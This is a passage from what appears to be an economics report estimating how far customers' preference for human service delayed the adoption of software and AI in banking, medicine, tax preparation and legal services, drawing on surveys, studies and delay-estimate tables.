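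The American Bankers Association's *Bank Customers Continue to Use Mobile Apps More Than Any Other Channel* (2025) gives a lower figure for branch use. In its October 2025 poll, 9% of customers mostly visited a branch and 54% mostly used an app. Even among Baby Boomers, only 12% favoured the branch. The association paid for the poll and represents banks, which save money when customers use apps. Morning Consult conducted the interviews online, so it probably missed many of the people most attached to branches. In 2017, the association's figure for apps was 26%, while the FDIC's figure for phones was 15%.

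Older customers have changed their own habits, so preferences can change without a younger generation replacing an older one. In 2013, 3.6% of householders aged 45 to 54 banked mainly by phone. Ten years later, when that generation was aged 55 to 64, 39.7% did. Among those aged 25 to 34 in 2013, the share rose from 12.8% to 66.4% over the same period.

### Small-business lending

Relationships have mattered most in lending, where the bank also has to decide whether to trust the customer. Relationship lending builds up over years. When the baker opens a business account, the bank can see her takings come in and her suppliers' bills go out. A loan officer visits the shop and perhaps gives her a small, short-term loan for a new oven, with the oven as security. The bank learns a little more from each repayment, so the next loan can be larger or cheaper. When she has a bad quarter, the officer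 can argue for renewing a loan that her accounts alone would not justify.

The drawback for the borrower is that rival banks see only her bad quarter, so they will charge her more or turn her down, which lets her own bank overcharge her.

The officer's judgement is hard to write down, so whoever approves the loan needs to know the baker or trust someone who does. That favours nearby lenders, so economists use the distance between a firm and its lender as a rough gauge of how much lending depends on personal knowledge. Petersen and Rajan (2002), in *Does Distance Still Matter*, found that small American firms were borrowing from more distant lenders and communicating with them in more impersonal ways. They considered whether firms had moved, banks had merged or the sample was unrepresentative, but none of these accounted for the change. They concluded that lenders had become more productive,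 which is consistent with officers using better records and communications to handle more loans.

Petersen and Rajan also found that distant borrowers no longer had to be the highest-quality ones. Ordinary small firms could now borrow from a bank whose staff rarely or never visited, which suggests that banks had changed how they judged risk.

Their data ended in 1993, and they guessed correctly that the change would speed up. Distances grew slowly before 1993 and much faster afterwards, and banks' adoption of credit scoring explains at least half of the acceleration. A bank can calculate a credit score from facts about the firm and its owner without sending anyone to the shop. But *Distance Still Matters* (Brevoort, Holmes and Wolken, 2010), which tested the trend on surveys of small firms from 1993, 1998 and 2003, describes the role of location as persistent.

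Loan size helps explain which borrowers moved first. Suppose an officer's visits and paperwork cost the bank $1,000 per loan. That is 5% of a $20,000 loan, enough to wipe out much of the profit, but only 0.1% of a $1 million loan. The bank therefore has a much stronger reason to automate small loans than large ones, whatever the borrowers think. AT&T had the same incentive to install dial equipment in big cities first.

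The spread of impersonal lending is some evidence that borrowers did not insist on a local officer, since a distant lender can grow only if firms agree to borrow from it. But this evidence is limited, because a firm that its local bank has turned down may accept a loan from any lender that offers one, and its choice doesn't show how much it would have paid to deal with an officer it knew. Better evidence would come from firms choosing between a local officer and a distant lender's software on the same terms. Drexler and Schoar's study of Chilean borrowers comes closest to this comparison, since a well-briefed successor served them as well as their old officer had.

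Relationship lending may keep an advantage in protecting firms during a crisis even as software improves, since AI credit scoring gave Italian firms no extra protection during the Covid crisis. A cautious owner might keep a loan officer in case of another crisis. To an observer, this would look like a preference for human contact, but it would disappear if AI lenders supported firms in trouble just as well.

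A customer knows within a week whether a banking app is convenient, but a business owner learns how an AI lender treats struggling firms only once firms start to struggle. If recessions come about once a decade, some owners will wait that long for the evidence, however good the software already is.

### Investment advice

A financial adviser chooses a mix of investments, keeps that mix steady as prices move, and helps the client plan for retirement, tax and inheritance. Much of the adviser's value may lie in talking a frightened client out of selling during a market crash. Around 2010, American firms began to offer robo-advisers, software that chooses the investments and keeps the mix steady. The client answers questions about age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, and the program buys a suitable set of low-cost funds and rebalances them automatically.

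In investment advice, the customer does pay more for a human. A robo-adviser typically charges about 0.25% of the portfolio each year, and a human adviser about 1%. On a $200,000 portfolio, that is $500 against $2,000. A client who thinks the two would invest equally well and still chooses the human is paying an extra $1,500 a year. In the delay formula, that client's human premium is at least 300% (m = 3).

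More than fifteen years after robo-advisers appeared, they still manage only a few percent of the money that Americans entrust to advisers. On its face, investment advice is the clearest case in banking of clients paying to keep a human adviser.

Three things weaken the case. First, the services differ. A questionnaire could not deal with a divorce, a family business or an elderly parent's care, so clients with those problems were buying something the software did not offer. Second, many clients may never have considered whether the $1,500 was worth paying. Advisers usually take their fee straight out of the portfolio, and a fee that clients do not notice cannot measure what they would willingly pay. Third, some clients leave their money where it is because moving it is a chore.

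Robo-advisers also have little room left to win these clients over by cutting prices. Their fees have stayed near 0.25% for years. If they fell to nothing, the client with $200,000 would save $2,000 a year instead of $1,500, which would tempt only those who put a fixed value of between $1,500 and $2,000 a year on having a person. The next wave of switching will have to come from better software, and AI that can discuss a divorce or talk someone out of selling is a much closer substitute for an adviser than a questionnaire was.

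Hybrid services have made it cheaper to keep a human adviser. In 2015 Vanguard, a large American fund manager, launched a service in which software manages the portfolio and clients can talk to a human adviser, for about 0.3% a year. It later added a software-only version at roughly half that price. For a client with $200,000, access to a person then cost about $300 a year, compared with the $1,500 gap between a traditional adviser and a robo-adviser. Many people who would not pay $1,500 will pay $300. Hybrid services therefore slow the move to software alone, but they also reduce the human time each client uses, so a forecaster interested in output should count most of the growth of hybrid services as automation.

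Surveys on AI and money tend to favor their sponsors' interests. The bankers' association found that customers love their apps, while the securities industry's survey with KPMG found growing demand for human advisers. Both findings could be true, since customers may want an app to check a balance and a person to help invest a pension. The topic also matters. Vereckey reports that clients would rather take embarrassing money problems to an AI, which suggests that a human adviser may put off someone in debt but comfort someone who has just inherited money.

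### Putting years on the preference

Any estimate of how long customers' preferences alone delayed these services depends heavily on judgement. Everyday banking offers the best basis for an estimate, because banks give customers of every age the same app. The lag between younger and older customers in adopting it is a rough upper limit on the delay that customers caused.

In 2023, 39.7% of householders aged 55 to 64 banked mainly by phone, a level that those aged 25 to 34 had reached five to six years earlier, in about 2017. Among householders aged 65 or older, the share was 19.3%, which the 25-to-34 group had passed eight or nine years earlier, in 2014 or 2015. Part of each gap reflects people who had no smartphone or were content to use a computer, rather than people who preferred human service. Halving the gaps to allow for this leaves a delay of about three years for the 55-to-64 group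 and four for the older group. Younger customers probably delayed switching by a year or two at most.

The Queens customers put the starting date for cash machines at 1977. The machines were convenient, so most hold-outs probably gave in within a few years of getting one nearby. Much more of the delay came from the banks, which took until about 2000 to install the machines everywhere. In small-business lending, borrowers' reluctance seems minor compared with lenders' difficulty in judging firms they had never visited.

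| Service | When a workable machine was available | When it served most clients | Best guess of delay due to preference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and deposits | Mid-1970s | Probably the 1990s | 3 years | 0 to 8 years |
| Everyday account management | Mid-1990s | About 2017 | 3 years | 1 to 6 years |
| Small-business loans | Mid-1990s, for small loans | Not yet clear | 2 years | 0 to 10 years |
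| Investment advice | About 2010, for portfolios only | Not yet | 10 years | 3 years to never |

The upper limit for small-business loans allows for owners who wait for a recession before they trust an AI lender. The range for investment advice is wide because no one yet knows whether clients stayed with their advisers out of attachment or because no software did the whole job. The best guess of ten years assumes that client preference accounts for more than half of the time since 2010, which could easily be too high.

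The table also mixes uncertainty about when clients will adopt with uncertainty about how many ever will. For cash and everyday banking, client preference delayed adoption by a few years but left few permanent hold-outs, since only 3.6% of households use tellers alone. For investment advice, it might limit adoption permanently. A large advice firm could narrow the range within a year or two by running a randomised price test like the one suggested earlier for a tax adviser.

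## Medicine: telehealth, diagnostic software and AI advice

Clinics have less freedom than banks to replace visits with software or even video calls, because the law limits who may treat patients and insurers decide which kinds of care they will pay for. Medicine therefore has more possible causes of delay than banking. It also offers a better chance to separate them, because the United States relaxed many of its rules on remote care almost at once in March 2020.

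### Telehealth and the rule changes of 2020

Telehealth is medical care by video or phone. Its history can show how long rules hold back a service that many patients are willing to use, but not whether patients would accept a machine, because telehealth patients still deal with a human doctor.

Telehealth was rare before the pandemic. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* cites an estimate that use among privately insured patients rose from 0.02 per 1,000 in 2005 to 6.57 per 1,000 in 2017. In January 2020, telehealth still made up less than 1% of private insurance claims. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or older, paid for it only in limited circumstances, with restrictions on where patients lived, whether they were already known to the practice and which providers could treat them, according to the *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (Centers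 for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2026).

In March 2020 Medicare began paying for remote visits with patients at home anywhere in the country, including visits with new patients and some visits by phone. It also paid doctors the same for remote and in-person visits and dropped patients' share of the cost, as *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* describes. The share of office-based doctors using telemedicine rose from 15.4% in 2019 to 85.9% in 2021, according to Myrick, Mahar and Ward (2026) in *Telemedicine Use Among Office-based Physicians in 2021 and 2024*. Patients' use peaked in 2020 and then fell for three years.

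| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients who used telehealth (% of those receiving any service that telehealth can provide) | 48 | 34 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 23 |

The pandemic drove part of the 2020 jump in telehealth use, so the later fall is better evidence of preference. Medicare's rules can't explain why the share of its patients using telehealth fell by almost half between 2020 and 2023, because it kept those rules relaxed until the end of September 2025. Many patients and doctors who could have carried on remotely went back to in-person visits once it was safe.

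Even so, telehealth use settled far above its pre-pandemic level. It made up 5.51% of private medical claim lines in the first quarter of 2026, according to AAPP's *Mental Health Continues To Drive Most Telehealth Claims*, at least five times its share in January 2020. Some of this gain came from equipment and habits doctors acquired during the pandemic, and some from the rules.

The October 2025 government shutdown comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules, because Congress let Medicare's expanded telehealth coverage lapse while the technology and patients' preferences stayed the same. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 17 days of October with the previous three months. The share of visits that took place remotely fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% among those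 in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative. Roll Call's *Doctors cancel telehealth appointments as Medicare coverage lapses* (2025) reported that doctors cancelled remote appointments. A permanent loss of coverage would probably have had a larger effect, because mental health care was still covered and Congress had renewed the other rules every time before.

State laws on payment have had smaller effects. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?* (Tanase, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of laws that make private insurers pay the same for remote and in-person care. In April 2021, 42% of community health centres in states with such laws used telehealth, compared with 29% elsewhere. The gap was smaller among newly diagnosed cancer patients (23.3% compared with 19.1%), and two studies of hospitals before the pandemic found no effect. States that passed these laws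 may also have favoured telehealth in other ways.

The kind of care matters more than any of these laws. In *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, telehealth accounted for 43.8% of visits in the group of specialties that used it most after the pandemic and 5.3% in the group that used it least. Nearly half of Medicare patients' mental health visits are virtual, according to Health Capital's *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists*. A psychiatrist mostly talks and listens, whereas a surgeon has to examine the patient, so the need for an examination probably explains much of the return to the office. But preference is a more likely reason that about half of mental health visits still happen in person.

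Australian patients who consulted remotely showed little interest in seeing the doctor's face. In *Uptake of video telehealth in general practice*, video's share of family doctors' remote consultations fell from 6.5% to 4.4% during 2022, and the rest were by phone. Video use rose only slightly after the government stopped paying for standard long phone consultations that July.

The rules may have delayed telehealth by less than the 2020 jump suggests. Use among privately insured patients grew by about 62% a year between 2005 and 2017, despite the restrictions. Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits* reports that 18.4% of patients had a telehealth claim in the first quarter of 2026. If the earlier growth had continued, use would have reached that level in about 2024, four years after the jump. New services rarely keep growing so fast,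 and the two figures measure slightly different things, so four years is closer to a minimum than a central estimate of how far the events of 2020 brought telehealth forward.

Patients' preferences seem to have had little effect on when telehealth arrived, but more on how much it was used once use levelled off. Total visits fell by 18% in the specialties that used telehealth most and by 14% in those that used it least, so remote care replaced in-person visits without increasing the total.

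### Diagnostic software

Patients have had almost no say in whether doctors use diagnostic software. Hospitals buy it, doctors consult it and insurers decide whether to pay extra. Its spread therefore shows how long other causes can delay adoption when patients' preferences play little part.

Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is the oldest example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 1998. Medicare began to pay extra for its use in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared the readings of 271 radiologists on more than 600,000 mammograms and found that the radiologists were no more accurate with the software than without it.

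A forecaster counting adoption would have called this software a success within ten years, although it did almost nothing to improve screening. Payment drove its adoption before it was good enough. Newer systems are much better. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers while cutting their reading work by 44%.

Screening for diabetic eye disease went further in April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result that no eye doctor has to check. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with disease that needed attention and 90% of those without. Its maker accepted liability for the software's mistakes and took out malpractice insurance, so patients still had someone to hold accountable.

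Patients accepted the test readily when it saved them a trip. Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered some of 164 young people with diabetes the AI test at their regular diabetes appointment and referred the rest to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

Few clinics offer the test, however. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for autonomous eye screening by mid-2023, though some 38 million Americans have diabetes. A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and see enough diabetic patients to cover the cost, and the test had no dedicated billing code until 2021.

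The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them for radiology. In Wu and colleagues' data, the AI procedure with the most claims (about 67,000) estimates blood flow to the heart from a CT scan. Billing records undercount radiology AI because insurers pay nothing extra for most of it. A hospital must therefore recover the cost by saving radiologists' time, but a radiologist still has to read each scan and sign the report.

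| Software | First FDA authorisation | Use in billing records | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram marking | 1998 | 74% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2008 | Weak technology until recently |
| Autonomous diabetic eye screening | 2018 | About 15,000 claims by mid-2023 | Payment and the cost of equipping clinics |
| Heart blood-flow analysis from CT scans | 2014 | About 67,000 claims by mid-2023 | Payment, and the need for a doctor to interpret the result |

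Doctors now use AI widely for other work. Fitt Insider's *Clinical AI Hits a Tipping Point* (2026) reports an American Medical Association finding that 81% of American doctors used some form of AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The doctor still sees the patient, so this is a hybrid service.

### How much patients would give up to see a doctor

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered more than 200 students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. Few studies in this literature observe real choices like these. Patients resisted less when the software advised a doctor instead of replacing one. Longoni and colleagues traced the resistance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was particular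 to each patient. That belief was more reasonable in 2019, when computers could not hold a conversation about a patient's circumstances, than it is now.

Later experiments have measured preference against other things patients value. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each respondent chose one visit from each of six pairs. The visits cost the same but differed in the AI's accuracy, its approvals and whether a clinician was present.

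| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital | 11.1 |

The accuracy figures are measured against an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, so improving the AI from a general practitioner's standard to better than a specialist's adds 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present does. If the effects are additive, the average respondent would prefer the weaker AI with a clinician in the room to the stronger one alone. But FDA approval and Mayo certification together add 22 points, more than the clinician does. Patients may want a clinician partly as a guarantee that the AI is safe, and institutions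 could provide that guarantee too.

Experiments that include prices can estimate in dollars how much more patients value a human consultation, and the estimates vary widely. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, Yim, Chung and colleagues asked 713 adults in Hong Kong to choose between consultations that differed in waiting time, accuracy, cost and provider. Respondents valued an AI-only consultation at $67 to $158 less than a human one, depending on the specialty, and were most averse to AI where the risk was higher. The value they placed on hybrid consultations fell between the two. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature. The group most averse to AI also knew the most about it, so familiarity alone may not win patients over.

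Other estimates are much lower. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments, all with hypothetical choices. In one, 203 tuberculosis patients in China would pay about $3 more for an AI working with a physician than for an AI alone. In another, 533 Australians would pay $79 to have AI assist with radiation therapy instead of running it. The gap between $3 and $158 partly reflects differences in income and illness, but a forecaster can't safely put any one of these figures into a model. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the review's 30 medical settings.

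Some of the apparent preference for doctors may be a reaction to the word "AI". Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, described a family doctor to 2,790 people in China and asked whether they would continue to see him. On a seven-point scale, willingness was 1.27 points lower if the doctor followed the AI's plan completely than if he used no AI, and still 0.68 points lower if the AI only organised his records. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were also less willing to book a doctor who used AI only for administration. Neither group was told of any benefit from the AI, such as a shorter wait or a better diagnosis.

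The same idea appeals to patients when it is worded differently. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 62% of about 12,700 patients felt positive about hospitals that use AI to assist diagnosis. Patients may see a hospital's AI as better equipment but a doctor's reliance on AI as a sign of lower competence.

A better test would separate loyalty to a particular doctor from a preference for human doctors in general. Chan and Cutler (2026) registered such a test, an experiment with 2,400 people, in *AI as Doctors*. It varies whether the alternative to the AI is the patient's usual doctor or a new one, as well as the waiting time, whether the AI can prescribe and who is liable for its errors. It then finds the price at which each person would switch. These choices are hypothetical too, and because the question has 48 versions, only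 about 50 people will answer each one.

### Chatbots and Utah's prescription pilot

Many people already ask AI chatbots for medical advice. In 2024 the health research organisation KFF found that about one in six American adults did so at least once a month. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health or wellness every week. These people chose to use a chatbot freely, but in most cases they probably weren't choosing it over a doctor, because a chatbot costs little or nothing, is available at any hour and doesn't stop anyone from booking an appointment.

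*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that offered hospital outpatients a chatbot before their appointments. The patients, 44% of them farmers, had booked about 25 hours ahead on average, and they missed only 6.6% of the appointments. Few can have treated the chatbot's advice as a substitute for the doctor's, although people who have already booked a visit are the least likely to do so.

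In most places, patients cannot rely entirely on a chatbot even if they want to. A chatbot can explain high blood pressure, but American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah made an exception in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. The patient uploads identification and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

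Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of safety. The state has started an independent review.

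Most of the resistance has come from the medical profession. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The FDA does not plan to intervene. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. A family doctor who renews a prescription may know that the patient fell last month or has started drinking again, while a system without the record has to rely on the patient to mention it.

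Patients may have been slow to sign up. Doctors were supposed to check the AI's work for the first 250 patients, and they were still reviewing every renewal in July, six months after the launch. That could mean fewer than 250 people had used the service, or the state had extended the checks. Low demand would not prove that patients distrust AI, because most people can already renew a prescription by calling their doctor's office or pharmacy, so the service saves them little.

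### Years of delay by cause

The table divides the delay so far among three groups of causes. The figures are best guesses. The split between rules and slow reorganisation is especially uncertain because clinics put off buying equipment until insurers will pay for its use.

| Service | Workable from | Delay measured to | Patients' preference | Licensing, payment and liability | Weak technology and slow reorganisation |
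|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth with a human doctor | About 2010 | 2020 | 1 year (0 to 3) | 6 years | 3 years |
| Autonomous diabetic eye screening | 2018 | 2026, still rare | 0 years (0 to 1) | 4 years | 4 years |
| AI prescription renewal | About 2024 | 2026, one state | 0 years (0 to 1) | 2 years | 0 years |

The low figure for preference in telehealth is based on how quickly patients took it up once insurers paid, and on how many kept using it when they no longer had to. The figure for eye screening is based on a clinic's offer of the test to young people, all of whom took it.

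It is harder to forecast when AI consultations will replace routine visits, because the causes of delay overlap. Suppose it takes six years for legislators to let an AI prescribe and for insurers to pay for its consultations, and four years for patients to get used to the idea. If patients spend those six years asking chatbots about their health, their reluctance may add no delay. If they start to adjust only when the service is available, it adds four years. A best guess is that patients' reluctance will add two years to the delay from law and insurance. It could plausibly add nothing, or patients might never accept the replacement, since the experiments in Hong Kong and the United States found a strong attachment to having a clinician involved.

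The effect of that attachment on adoption depends on how much of the bill the patient pays. Suppose a visit costs $120 and an insured patient pays $30 of it. Even a free AI would save her only $30, so if she values seeing a doctor at $67, the lowest of the Hong Kong estimates, she will keep seeing one. She would switch if she had to pay the full $120, though a patient who valued the doctor at $158 would not. Insurance rules that reduced what patients pay could therefore lower the adoption ceiling even if patients' preferences stayed the same.

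## Law and tax: document software, search tools and licensed advisers

The evidence from tax preparation is easier to interpret than the medical evidence because Americans who hire a preparer pay the whole fee themselves and could legally do their own returns with software that has been cheap for about thirty years. Law is more like medicine because much of the work is restricted to licensed lawyers. The cost of legal work also depends on how hard an opponent fights.

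### Who prepares American tax returns

Figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) go back to 1987. The earliest are in Toder's *Changes in Tax Preparation Methods, 1993-2003* (2005). *Return Preparer Industry Analysis*, by Langetieg, Payne and Vigil, covers 2004 to 2013, and the IRS's *Calendar Year Projections of Individual Returns by Major Processing Categories* (2025) covers 2024.

| Year | Paid preparer (% of returns) | Taxpayer using software (%) | Taxpayer by hand (%) |
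|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 48 | Very few | About half |
| 1993 | 51 | Under 8 | 41 |
| 2003 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| 2013 | 57 | No figure | No figure |
| 2024 | 53 to 59 | 41 to 47 | Under 7 |

The 2024 figures are ranges because 10.3 million paper returns could belong in any of the three columns. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, puts the share of returns done by paid preparers at 57%, but that matches the share for electronic returns only.

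Tax software gained almost entirely from people who used to fill in the forms by hand. Paid preparers' share of returns has fallen somewhat since 2003 but is still larger than it was in 1993. AI chatbots have hardly changed this so far. According to the IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026), professionals filed 53.1% of the electronic returns received by 24 April, compared with 53.4% at the same point in 2025. If their share kept falling at that pace, they would still file half of electronic returns in 2036.

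Tax preparers use software too, so their clients get both software and a person's help. The average preparer completed 64 returns in 2004 and 82 in 2010, partly because many people who prepared only a few returns dropped out. The total number of returns preparers completed rose only 2% over the same period. Automation can therefore raise output per worker even while clients keep choosing a person.

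### Why so many filers still pay

Many filers pay because their affairs are complicated. CPA Practice Advisor's *Major Life Events Prompt More Americans to Turn to Tax Preparers* describes a survey in which 53% of those who prepared their own returns would consider hiring a professional within two years. The leading reasons were a more complicated tax situation (55%), changes in tax law (27%) and a lack of time or energy (25%). In a study of 308 taxpayers covered by Accounting Today's *DIY vs. tax pro*, those who paid a preparer most often named an accurate return as their main aim, while software users most often named a smaller tax bill. The preparers' clients were older and better paid, and more of them itemised their deductions.

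Filers who pay for accuracy are partly paying for reassurance, because preparers do not reliably produce accurate returns. GAO found errors in an estimated 60% of the returns that preparers completed for 2006 to 2009, compared with 50% of those that taxpayers completed themselves. Preparers get the harder returns, which may account for the gap. But when investigators posed as clients at 19 preparers, only two calculated the right refund, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Why do low-income families use tax preparers?* About two thirds of registered preparers have no professional credential, and most states let anyone work as a preparer.

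Saving time may explain much of the rest. The Tax Policy Center (2005) simulated how much time and money each method of preparing a return would take for each group of filers. After adjusting for differences between the people who choose each method, it found that each group on average picked the one that took the least time and money combined. If so, the fee can make sense for a preparer's typical client even without a special preference for dealing with a person.

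In *Experts, Commercial Software, and the Internal Revenue Service*, Reed, Wagner and colleagues tested which filing method taxpayers chose when they didn't have to pay for it. They had 146 Texas taxpayers prepare the same return three times in random order, once each with a licensed tax expert, popular commercial software and the IRS's free online forms. The researchers covered the costs, about $202 for the expert and $5 for the software. Of the participants willing to file with one of the three, 76% chose the expert and 22% the commercial software. The year before, 27% of participants had used a preparer and 33% had used software. The rest had not filed or had used another method.

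So roughly 30% to 50% of these participants wanted a person when it was free but had not paid for one. In the dollar version of the delay model, their h lies between zero and about $200. The expert also found the typical participant a larger refund ($333 against $252.50), but trust in the software predicted which method people chose, and the size of the refund did not. Participants' median income was under $20,000 and their returns were simple, so richer filers with harder returns might pay much more. The participants also only said how they would file, although they had just tried all three methods.

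Cheaper software will not attract many of the remaining clients, because simple returns are often free already. Crandall-Hollick and Boddupalli report in *We Don't Know How Many People File Their Taxes For Free* that the maker of TurboTax prepared 8 million free returns in 2025. The IRS's free service, Direct File, handled only about 140,000 returns in the 2024 fiscal year, and the government has since closed it.

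Better software could win over more filers. An AI that asks the right questions about a divorce or a rented flat would remove the most common reason for hiring a preparer. The best guess is that 20% of filers would still pay a person, with a range of 5% to 40%. The low end fits the finding that filers choose the cheapest method, and the high end fits the Texans' preference for an expert.

Surveys about AI itself do little to narrow that range. *Americans trust AI more than a CPA to do their taxes* (Fore, 2025) reported a survey in which respondents favoured AI over certified accountants. *Clients value human relationships over AI efficiencies* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that most accounting clients would prefer AI to have no part in the work. The filing figures, which barely moved, are better evidence than either.

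### Document review: a job clients never saw

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, and law firms have long employed many junior or temporary lawyers to read them. The client never meets these lawyers, so personal attachment to them can't have delayed the adoption of software that does their job.

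Searching by hand or keyword was never very reliable. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers believed their searches had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents in a case, but they had found about a fifth. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack showed that software trained on a sample of lawyers' decisions could match or beat a full manual review while people read only about 2% of the documents. Andrew Peck, a federal judge, approved this method, called predictive coding, in February 2012. In 2015 he wrote that courts would allow any party to use it on its own documents.

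A 2012 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that reading documents accounted for 73% of the cost of producing them. It named two obstacles to predictive coding. Lawyers feared that a court might reject the results, and law firms stood to lose income from the reading. Peck's rulings dealt with the first obstacle within about three years. The second remains, and Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, still treat large savings from such software as a hope. Good data on how many cases use predictive coding are scarce, but clients' preference for people probably did not delay its adoption.

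### Online legal documents and the rules on who may give advice

Consumers readily adopted legal software, and the main resistance came from the legal profession. Most American states forbid anyone but a licensed lawyer to apply the law to a particular person's circumstances. A company can legally sell a blank will but may be committing a crime if it tells the buyer how to complete it. In 1999 a federal court in Texas relied on such a rule to ban Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and contracts. The state legislature exempted such software within months.

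LegalZoom, which has sold online wills, company formations and trademark filings since 2001, has faced lawsuits over unauthorised practice of law for much of its history. Curl and colleagues list cases in Missouri (2011), North Carolina (2015), California (2017) and New Jersey (2024). In Missouri the company compensated customers and changed how it worked. The company still grew, and told investors in 2021 that it had formed about a tenth of all new American limited liability companies the year before. Its customers wanted routine documents, and probably few of them had a lawyer they felt attached to.

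The rules do more harm where people need advice as well as a form. More than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose by default because they never respond. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but defendants have to decide whether to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the decision. Offering the same help through an AI tool would carry the same risk of prosecution.

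Arizona and Utah show how much the rules matter. Arizona abolished its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses operating under the new rules rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tried a similar reform but then tightened the entry requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints. Clients' tastes are unlikely to have moved in opposite directions in two neighbouring states over three years.

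### People who go to court without a lawyer

The rules on unauthorised practice don't stop people from asking a chatbot to draft their own lawsuit, and many now seem to do so. People without lawyers filed about 23,000 federal civil suits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the source of these counts, found that the share of civil cases without a lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8%. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 18% of those from early 2026, compared with 1% in 2023.

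AI may not be the main cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt and missed payments were growing. It also questions the detector, because the accuracy benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal text. Shah and Levy's own check partly answers that objection, since the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before modern chatbots. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, but the increase is concentrated in cases that mostly require a clear account of events, such as civil rights complaints, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. That pattern fits AI, but it also fits hardship, since poorer people rarely bring patent cases.

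AI may not help people without lawyers much yet. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million filings and found no improvement in these litigants' win rate. Courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI drafting. Georgetown Law interprets Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, pointing to slightly fewer losses and slightly more settlements. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) offers a reason for the poor results: people without lawyers don't know court procedure, which is a separate problem from legal reasoning. For example, a chatbot can write a persuasive complaint for someone who then files it in the wrong court.

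Most of the people behind the surge in filings probably could not afford a lawyer and were choosing between a chatbot and no help at all. The surge is therefore weak evidence of how many clients would choose AI over a lawyer at the same price.

### Whether cheaper legal work makes the law cheaper

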